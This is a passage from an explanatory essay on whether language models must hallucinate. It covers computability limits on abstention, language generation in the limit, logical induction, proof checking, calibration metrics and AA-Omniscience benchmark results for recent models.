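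The same arithmetic applies when we average two weather forecasters' predictions, and it doesn't make the combined forecast wrong. Karpowicz says the theorem does not prove that a model's output must be false. In one of the paper's examples, a model is given documents that don't mention Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" from memory, which is true but not supported by the documents. Karpowicz also compares the result with Gödel's theorem, but only as speculation, and the proofs neither rely on the comparison nor imply it.

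### The price of never being wrong

The arguments that do prove a model will make errors all apply only if it has to answer. Imamura considers a model that may reply "yes", "no" or "abstain", and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. A program that always abstains never hallucinates, so error is avoidable. The issue is then how many questions a program can answer without ever being wrong.

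In a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, some sentences are provable, some are refutable (the system proves their negation), and the rest are neither. Imamura points out that no program that always finishes can output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one, even if it is allowed to abstain on the rest. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1950s, and the paper's contribution is to apply it to abstention.

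To see why, first suppose that a program called JUDGE reads the text of other programs and always finishes. It answers "yes" if the program it reads prints "yes", and "no" if that program prints "no". If the program prints anything else, or never finishes, JUDGE may abstain. We can then write a program called TWIST that runs JUDGE on TWIST's own text. If JUDGE answers "yes", TWIST prints "no". If JUDGE answers "no" or abstains, TWIST prints "yes".

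TWIST always prints one of the two words, so JUDGE has to answer correctly about it. But TWIST makes either answer wrong, as in the proof about halting, and if JUDGE abstains, it fails on a case it was supposed to cover. JUDGE therefore cannot exist.

This carries over to formal systems because a system with enough arithmetic can verify any finished run of a program. If a program prints "yes", the system can prove the sentence "this program prints 'yes'", and if the program prints "no", the system can refute that sentence. A program that separated all provable sentences from all refutable ones could therefore do JUDGE's job.

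A search through all the system's theorems would eventually answer every sentence that the program fails to cover, but it would run forever on sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. If the search stops after an hour, it always finishes, but it abstains on every sentence whose shortest proof takes longer to find.

A longer search covers more sentences. But no computable rule can give every sentence a long enough time limit, because a search with those limits would be the impossible program. The search must also leave infinitely many sentences uncovered, since we could add any finite list of them to the program along with their answers. Imamura proves a similar limit for harder classes of questions, where it holds even for programs allowed to run forever.

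The limit doesn't apply to theories in which a program can decide every sentence, such as Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication, and the usual first-order theory of the real numbers. This may not help much in practice. Xu and colleagues note that the time needed to decide a sentence of Presburger arithmetic grows doubly exponentially with its length, so a program would still have to abstain on many long sentences.

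Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate or should abstain. A model could cover every mathematical question anyone is likely to ask and still leave infinitely many uncovered.

### When rewording a question causes errors

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about abstention from a different starting point. They say that a system reasons consistently if it answers a question correctly however we word it. They prove that, for some collections of arithmetic problems, a program can answer every problem correctly if each has one fixed wording. But any program that accepts every equivalent wording of these problems and always answers is wrong infinitely often.

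In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 unit from two treatments that deliver 1/10 and 1/2 of a unit per second. The quickest plan is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If the rates were equal, any split between the treatments would take the same time.

The difficulty comes from how a question may describe a number. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a question give a number as a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Suppose the first rate is exactly 1/2, and the program for the second begins by printing 0.5, 0.50 and 0.500. The second rate may still turn out to be slightly higher or lower than 1/2, and this determines which treatment to use.

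Someone who has the AI's code can exploit this. In simplified form, the program in the question contains a copy of the AI and keeps adding zeros until the copy answers. It then makes the second rate slightly higher or lower, whichever makes the answer wrong. In the programming language MATLAB, the whole question requires at most about 3,300 more characters than the AI's own program.

For a language model, that program includes the network's weights. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at a common level of precision, far more than the model can read at once. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, but a neural network may have no separate part for this. They also argue that human-level AI must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scroll bar could find the 1 at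 the end of any string of zeros. Real chatbots accept only questions of limited length.

The theorem is therefore narrower than its description suggests. The paper introduces the idea of consistent reasoning with an example, two ways of asking whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. The proof does not show that a program must fail on rewordings like these, which state the heights directly.

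They also prove that no checking program, even one that makes random choices, can detect the errors on every input with a probability above one half. From this they conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. But the theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible input. A checker could still be right about 95% of the answers people actually ask it to check.

They also show that, for the same problems, a single program can take any wording and a time limit, and return either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". If the two rates differ, the program finds the answer when the time limit is long enough, because the approximations eventually move apart. If the rates are equal, it always returns "I don't know", because no number of matching digits proves them equal.

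Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can work out in advance which questions it would eventually be able to answer. A program has to try each question and give up if time runs out. The time-limited search for proofs works the same way, so both results are reasons to prefer systems that attempt a question, verify what they find and abstain if they find nothing.

### Which questions do the results cover?

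The table sorts the results by how far they reach, from some possible question to the questions that people typically ask.

| Result | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first theorem | At least one question for each model | The "truth" is built from the models' own answers |
| Xu and colleagues, second theorem | Infinitely many questions for each model | The same |
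| Halting problem | Infinitely many real questions about programs | The system must always answer and accept questions of any length |
| Bastounis and colleagues | Infinitely many wordings of simple arithmetic problems | The same, and questions may describe numbers by programs |
| Imamura | Infinitely many provable or refutable sentences, on which the system errs or abstains | The system must always finish |
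| Sikka and Sikka | Tasks too long for the computation available | The system must answer without tools or a shorter method |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Typical questions, on which errors can be rare | Correct and possibly enormous training data |

None of the computability theorems gives a minimum error rate for typical questions. The statistical bound on facts that appear only once in the training text does give one for pretrained models, but a finished system can avoid those errors by abstaining.

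## Can a machine state only truths without being able to decide truth?

If people choose the questions, a program that always finishes and never errs must abstain on infinitely many provable or refutable sentences. A program that chooses its own statements has a much easier task. In *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sergia asked about an intermediate case, in which a program is given only true statements of a simple formal system and has to write new ones.

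In Sergia's setup, one machine prints the system's true statements one by one by applying the rules to statements it already has. An idealised predictor learns from the first n statements. Given the beginning of a true statement, it should then complete it so that the whole is true. Sergia suspected that no program could compute or even approximate the probabilities this requires, and that a language model given more and more truths would memorise them but fail on unseen ones.

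### A program that writes nothing but theorems

This suspicion overlooks the difference between listing theorems and deciding which sentences are theorems. The following program needs only a list:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let k be the number of tosses.
2. List the system's theorems until the k-th one appears.
3. Write out that theorem one symbol at a time.

Every theorem has some chance of appearing, and non-theorems have none. If the axioms are true, so is every output. The program works even for Peano arithmetic, where no program can decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, because it never has to test a sentence that somebody else supplies.

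It can also do the task Sergia set. Given the beginning of a theorem, it goes through the list until it finds a theorem with that beginning. The search runs forever only if no theorem begins that way.

The probabilities are not a problem either. The first ten theorems on the list account for all but 1/1,024 of the program's outputs, so after listing ten we know to within 0.1% how often an output begins with, say, a bracket. Sergia also suspected that the share of theorems beginning with a given symbol would go up and down forever as the list grew, but that depends on the order of the list. If infinitely many theorems begin with a bracket and infinitely many don't, a program that prints only theorems can alternate between the two kinds, so that the share settles at a half, or print them in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the last, so that it never settles.

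This program starts from the axioms, while Sergia's predictor has only examples. But that predictor, an idealised method called Solomonoff induction, predicts a sequence about as well as any program can, apart from a limited total amount of error. The machine itself is a program that predicts its own list perfectly, so the predictor would eventually continue the list correctly. Solomonoff induction is not computable, but a much simpler learner can also write new theorems. If the system uses ordinary logic, the learner can take any theorem A and write "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on.

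Those outputs are useless, but they show that stating new truths and deciding truth are separate abilities. This holds even for sets of truths that no program can list in full. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* that a program can keep producing new members of a given infinite set, with only finitely many errors, exactly when some program can list an infinite part of the set. No program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, but a program can easily list an infinite part of them, such as "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 1 + 1 = 3" and so on.

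Some sets fail this condition. Li and colleagues build one by removing a number from every listable set that contains large enough numbers. The remaining set contains no infinite listable set, although at most 19 of the numbers below a million are missing. A program that makes no random choices and keeps producing new numbers will therefore make infinitely many errors. But a program that picked ever larger numbers at random would almost certainly make only finitely many, so we can infer little from this obstacle about how often a program must be wrong.

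### Learning from true examples alone

Learning theorists study whether a learner can find new truths without knowing the rules. They use "language" to mean any set of strings, so a language can represent all the true statements about some subject, and a list of candidate languages can represent the ways the world might be. An adversary secretly picks one candidate and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. Nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right.

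In 1967 Mark Gold studied learners that must, from some point on, always name the language correctly. He showed that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it.

A small example, simplified from one in Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), *Language Generation in the Limit*, shows the difficulty. The candidates are these sets of whole numbers:

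- all integers
- 0 and up
- −1 and up
- −2 and up, and so on

The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner must guess this at some point, because it may be the answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. In the end the adversary has shown every integer, so the right answer was "all integers", but the learner has kept returning to wrong guesses.

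A learner that only has to produce new members of a set can add one to the largest number it has seen. The result belongs to every candidate set, so the learner never has to identify the true one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the same is possible for any finite or infinite list of candidate languages, as long as each language is infinite. The obvious method, sticking with the first candidate that fits the examples, can fail. If "all integers" comes first and the truth is "−1 and up", no example will ever rule out "all integers", so the learner may keep producing wrong numbers such as −5.

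In their more cautious method, the learner considers the first t candidates at step t and discards those that don't fit the examples. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the previous one, and the learner produces a new member of the last one. Suppose the candidates are in the order above and the first four examples are 4, −1, 7 and 2. The learner discards "0 and up". "All integers" is critical because it comes first, and "−1 and up" is critical because it lies inside "all integers". "−2 and up" is not critical because it doesn't lie inside "−1 and up". The learner therefore produces a number from "−1 and up", such as 0.

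To see why this works in general, suppose the true language is number z on the list. Only finitely many candidates come before it, and any that lacks a true string stops fitting once the adversary reveals that string. Once all of those are ruled out, every earlier candidate that remains contains the true language, so the true language stays critical from then on. If the learner has also reached step z, it picks either the true language or a language inside it, so its output is true.

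The learner cannot detect when it has reached this point, and until then it may produce falsehoods. It must also be able to check whether any string belongs to any candidate. Li and colleagues show that this requirement matters by giving a family of sets in which each set has a program that generates from it, but no single program works for all of them. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, add that the number of examples needed can be infeasibly large even for regular languages, the sets that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The theorem refutes the claim that nobody can learn to produce new truths from true examples, but it doesn't estimate how much text a real model would need.

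Some families of languages are too large to put in a list, and for these generation is sometimes impossible. Li and colleagues found the exact condition under which it is possible. Each language must have a witness, a finite set of its own members, chosen so that the following holds after any finite set of examples. If any languages fit the examples and have witnesses that have already appeared, then all such languages have infinitely many members in common. The learner can then safely produce one of those members.

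### The price in breadth

Suppose the true language is "all integers" and the smallest example so far is −100. Once the method has reached "−100 and up" on its list, it produces nothing below −100 until the adversary shows a smaller number. Its output is always correct, but at every moment it excludes infinitely many truths. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that repeatedly calls a generator good, adding one more "very" each time. All of its sentences are valid English, but they cover almost none of the language.

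Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could avoid this narrowness, meaning that, given enough random examples, it could produce every unseen true string and no false one. They proved that, for any family in which Gold's task is impossible, no generator can do this if a program can tell which strings the generator can produce. Such a program exists for every generator that writes one token at a time, even one with tools attached.

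The idea of the proof is that such a generator could be used to identify the language. Its possible outputs, together with the examples, would be exactly the true strings. One could compare them with each candidate language on more and more strings and eventually identify the right one, but Gold and Angluin showed that this identification is impossible. Making the argument rigorous for random examples takes more work. If breadth is not required, the probability of an error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

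Under the theorem, a falsehood with a probability of one in a trillion counts the same as a common one, so the theorem gives no error rate for a chatbot. Its breadth requirement is also extreme, since every unseen truth must be a possible output at the same time.

Cai and colleagues use a milder measure. They rank the true strings by importance and count those that the generator produces before they appear among the examples. A generator that makes no random choices can guarantee half of them in the long run, but no more. This limit holds even if the generator is given the language, because the adversary can keep revealing the most important string left, so the two take turns. If the adversary has to fix its order in advance, a generator that makes random choices can secure 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

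*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method can do much worse, with a share that falls to zero. It also finds that validity and breadth conflict again if the generator has to cover each part of the language well, not just do well on average. Tolerating some errors can help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a family of languages that allows that combination but nothing stricter.

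### Detecting errors needs examples of errors

Another program might catch the falsehoods that a generator produces. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that receives true examples and can check, for any string, whether a language model can produce it. From some point on, the detector's answers about whether the model produces any falsehoods must all be correct. They proved that this is possible for exactly the families for which Gold's task is possible.

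An example with the integers shows why. Suppose a model can produce any integer. It makes no errors if the truth is "all integers", but it does if the truth is "0 and up". The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports errors, which it eventually must because the truth could be "0 and up". The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports errors again, then shows −2, and so on. Every integer is eventually shown, so the truth is "all integers" and the model made no errors, but the detector reported them infinitely often.

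Labelled falsehoods remove the difficulty. Suppose someone goes through all the strings and marks each one true or false. The detector can report "no errors" until it reaches a string marked false that the model can produce. If the model can produce any falsehoods, the detector will eventually reach one. Kalavasis and colleagues found that labelled falsehoods also make it possible to combine truth with full breadth for any list of candidates.

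Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That is reasonable if the feedback is accurate, but their proof assumes that every label is correct and that the labels eventually cover every string. Judges in preference training often approve convincing falsehoods, and Karbasi and colleagues leave mistaken labels as an open problem. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever errs, whereas a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is wrong, which may be easy to look up.

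### Logical induction

The programs discussed so far either state a sentence or leave it out. Mathematicians also have varying degrees of confidence in unproved conjectures. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this well, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves those probabilities over time.

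Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the program sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read its price as a probability. Traders are programs that buy or sell shares after seeing the price history. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. To measure these gains and losses, they value the trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the sentences proved so far.

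A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Several properties follow from this definition:

- **The prices settle down.** If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Proved sentences become certain.** If the price of a proved sentence stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time.
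- **The prices become coherent.** Here this means that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and they cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys both pays 50 cents for shares worth at least $1, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

A theorem's price can also be close to $1 long before the prover reaches it. If a series of theorems is easy to write down but increasingly hard to prove, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If no efficient method can predict some distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" will be close to 10 cents until the program has time to compute the digit.

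To show that a logical inductor exists, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into one. They list the traders, limit each one's budget, and give less weight to those later in the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the program searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains never total more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

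Suitable prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders who bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

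None of this contradicts Gödel. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price approaches a value strictly between 0 and $1, even if the sentence is true, so the program never settles the matter. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the prices in a market that paid out only on proofs would measure provability. Logical induction instead values shares under every assignment of truth values not yet ruled out, so the prices of an unprovable sentence and its negation can add up to $1.

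Logical induction doesn't decide which sentences are theorems either. The price of a theorem approaches $1, but no program can calculate for every sentence a day by which its price will be close to its final value. With such a program, we could wait until that day and answer "yes" if the price was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. We would then be right about every provable and every refutable sentence, which Imamura's argument shows is impossible for a program that always finishes.

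Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force and checks them against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences being traded. With 300 sentences, there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor, so the price of a particular sentence on a particular day may be badly wrong. The result shows that a program can have reasonable and improving confidence in statements it can't decide, but not that language models do.

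### A model proposes and a checker decides

A practical way to state only theorems is to have a language model write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a proof checker check each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the system outputs the theorem. Otherwise, the model tries again or the system reports that it found nothing. The model can be wrong most of the time without the system outputting a false statement. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being a valid proof, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

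In principle, a program could find the same proof by going through all possible texts in order, but for most interesting theorems this would take far too long. A model that has learned what proofs look like can try likely ones first. Plausibility is useful here because it only affects which proofs the model tries, and a proof is accepted only if it passes the checker. Claude's help with the Lean version of the fifth Busy Beaver proof is an example.

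A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Li and colleagues describe how this could have gone wrong in their own work. They used Lean to check their condition for when generation is possible, which is meant to cover families of languages too large to list. If they had numbered the languages 1, 2, 3 and so on in Lean, it would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have applied only to families that can be listed, for which Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that generation is always possible.

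The order of a few words can matter as much. "For every language, there is a generator that works" is trivial, because the generator can be a rule that names the first unseen member of that language. The claim that needs proving is "There is a generator that works for every language in the family." Both can be stated formally, so a checker would accept a correct proof of the first from someone who believed they had proved the second.

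Readers also have to find out which results the check covers. Li and colleagues say their Lean files leave out the results about what programs can compute, including the one about the set with at most 19 numbers missing below a million. Those results rest on ordinary written proofs.

A checked proof is also only as good as its axioms and its assumptions about the world. A checker can confirm that a sample with 3.2 mg of lead exceeds a limit of 3 mg, but somebody has to measure the lead. A system can't work out a stranger's birthday by proof, so it needs a record of the date to state it correctly.

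## How well does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A system that writes proofs can withhold whatever its checker rejects, but most questions of fact have no such checker. A model that answers them from memory can avoid errors only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and abstain when that estimate is low. Users also need the estimate to decide which answers to verify.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

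Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the model answers "1912". Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of that exact wording. If the model gave "19" a probability of 0.9 and then "12" a probability of 0.8, the result is 0.72. But the model would also have given some probability to "in 1912" and "It opened in 1912", so 0.72 understates its confidence in the year.

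Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of ten sampled answers give 1912, in any wording, the model's confidence in 1912 is 70%. This method groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and requires generating ten answers instead of one.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, and it need not match the other two figures. A model can write "I'm 95% sure" about a year that it gives in only half of its samples. But most chatbot users have no other measure of the model's confidence.

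### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of 90% for five of its answers and 60% for the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

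ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

The Brier score treats each answer separately. It takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and squares it. A right answer at 90% costs 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The average is

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

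For both measures, lower is better. They can disagree, however. Imagine another model that also gets six of the ten questions right but states 60% every time. Its ECE is zero, which is perfect, yet its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. Its confidence gives no help in telling the right answers from the wrong ones, and the Brier score takes this into account because it is the sum of three parts:

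Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which for the first model is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy of 60%. Both groups are 20 points away, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Replacing the first model's confidence figures of 90% and 60% with 80% and 40% would reduce the calibration term to zero and improve the score to 0.20, although the model's answers would be no more accurate than before.

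A calibration figure means little without the model's accuracy beside it. A model that picks at random from four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A model can also be always right but poorly calibrated, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 51% of its samples on every question. Its most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 51%, so its ECE is 0.49. Even its Brier score is worse than the random guesser's, at 0.24 against 0.19, because the score here measures how well each model's confidence predicts whether its own answer is right.

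### Good calibration after pretraining, worse after later training

Early language models did badly on these measures. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated when the models answered questions, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They then looked for ways to improve the calibration, including further training and adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

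Two years later, however, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True". The same answer can be worded in many ways, but P(True) avoids that problem because the model chooses only between "True" and "False". The results were encouraging across a range of tasks.

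They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. This estimate rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for solving a mathematical word problem, so it depended on the information available for that question, not only on how familiar the subject was. But the models struggled to calibrate P(IK) on kinds of tasks they had not been trained on.

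OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known evidence about how training after pretraining affects calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ECE was 0.074.

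The formula for preference training suggests why. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of an answer that judges preferred 60% of the time by about 58. Suppose a pretrained model gives such an answer a probability of 60%, and answers like it are correct 60% of the time. Training raises the probability to about 99%, but answers like it are still correct only 60% of the time.

Training with rewards can make a model less calibrated even if the judges make no mistakes. A model that earns a point for each correct answer does best by always giving its most likely answer. After enough of this training, its probabilities reflect which answer it has learned to give, and no longer how often such answers are right. Developers can also reward calibration directly, but ordinary rewards for approval or correctness do not.

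The GPT-4 result covers only one model and single-letter answers. Even with an average gap of seven points between confidence and accuracy, the model's confidence is still useful for many purposes.

### Why a predictor of tokens can be calibrated about meanings

For multiple-choice questions, the probability of a token is also the probability of an answer. It is less obvious why a model trained on single tokens should be calibrated about the meaning of a sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this on open-ended questions, measuring confidence by how many sampled answers had the same meaning. Base models were "remarkably calibrated" by this measure.

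The explanation resembles the one for why pretraining makes δ small in the bound on hallucination. Correcting a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text lowers the loss. A network can learn this correction if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It can do this when asked for the capital of Australia, but not for a long calculation, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written.

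The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly but not when they write out their reasoning first. The experiments supported both predictions. They also showed that reinforcement learning after pretraining damaged calibration, as it did in GPT-4.

On this account, base models are calibrated to the text they are trained on. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes its measure as quantifying how close a model's probabilities are to those of the pretraining data. If 70% of documents agree on an answer, a perfect predictor of the text is 70% confident in it. Over 100 such questions, that predictor is also calibrated about the facts if the majority answer is right on 70. If popular misconceptions mean that the majority is right on only 40, the predictor is overconfident by 30 points, and pretraining will not correct it. Good calibration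 on trivia therefore partly reflects how reliable people's writing on trivia is.

### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading models now write out reasoning before they answer, which seems to make the confidence they state as a percentage better match their accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to habits such as trying another approach and backtracking.

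This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning spoils calibration in base models, because the two experiments measured different things. Before it reasons, a model has little basis for predicting how its samples will divide among different answers. Once it has reasoned, the steps are part of the text it is continuing, so a percentage it writes then can reflect a failed check, for example, or two methods that gave different results.

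A model whose calibration has improved may still be poorly calibrated. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were typically overconfident and often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers. Deeper reasoning made them more overconfident, plausibly because a long argument for a wrong answer contains many sentences that support that answer. Asking the models to check their reasoning for flaws improved calibration in some and worsened it in at least one.

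More reasoning also doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to abstain. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning model o3 gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The model answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

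### Guessing and abstaining in late 2026

The most useful recent figures on factual questions come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It records whether a model answers and whether the answer is right, but doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 3,000 questions on law, health, business, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each is asked once, and models answer without tools.

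The firm's "hallucination rate" has a particular definition, given in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

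Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These results are from the highest effort settings, and the table lists them beside accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of right and wrong ones |
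|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 76–86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |

Several of these entries follow from the definitions. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. If its accuracy is a, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, so a is about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is between those of the two Claude models.

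At least three quarters of the answers GPT-6.2 Astra committed to were right, so the 59% is not an overall error rate. The rate can also misrank models by number of wrong answers. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it had fewer questions left to get wrong.

For the same reason, a model's rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose it gets 50 questions out of 100 right, declines 40 and gets 10 wrong, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of those it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 50%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the firm's list, at 8%, but its name suggests that it has under two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

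Which model in the table is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 leads on it. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon would be about level, at 43 and 44. With a nine-point penalty, Gemini 4 Argon would lead with about 29, and Fable 5.2 would fall to −29. These figures assume that the models answer as they did in the test, but a model told of a heavy penalty might abstain more.

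*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes models as well calibrated when they rarely guess. This is a loose use of the term, since a model may estimate its chances accurately and still guess. If it gives its best guesses a 30% chance of being right, and 30% of them are, it is calibrated even if it chooses to answer. Benchmarks that score only accuracy encourage that choice. The hallucination rate therefore depends on both whether a model can detect its own ignorance and whether it then abstains.

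Models have improved quickly on this test. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. Only three leading models had a net score above zero. A year later the best score was 67. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered scores by 2 points on average, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

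Models' tendency to guess has both fallen and risen. On the original questions, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On the revised questions, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A permanent limit on models' ability to recognize their own ignorance would not produce these swings, which are more likely to come from developers' training choices.

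A model that abstains gives up its lucky guesses, which lowers its accuracy. On the original set of questions, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 50% for Argon, 5 points below Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra had a higher accuracy, 63%, but guessed far more often, and its net score on that set was 43, almost the same as Argon's 42.

All these figures are for models answering from memory. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may work well with tools, since it can use a search engine for questions it can't answer itself. For such a system, recognising when it doesn't know an answer matters more than knowing many facts, and the test's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often the final answer would be right.

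### Forecasts of events that have not happened

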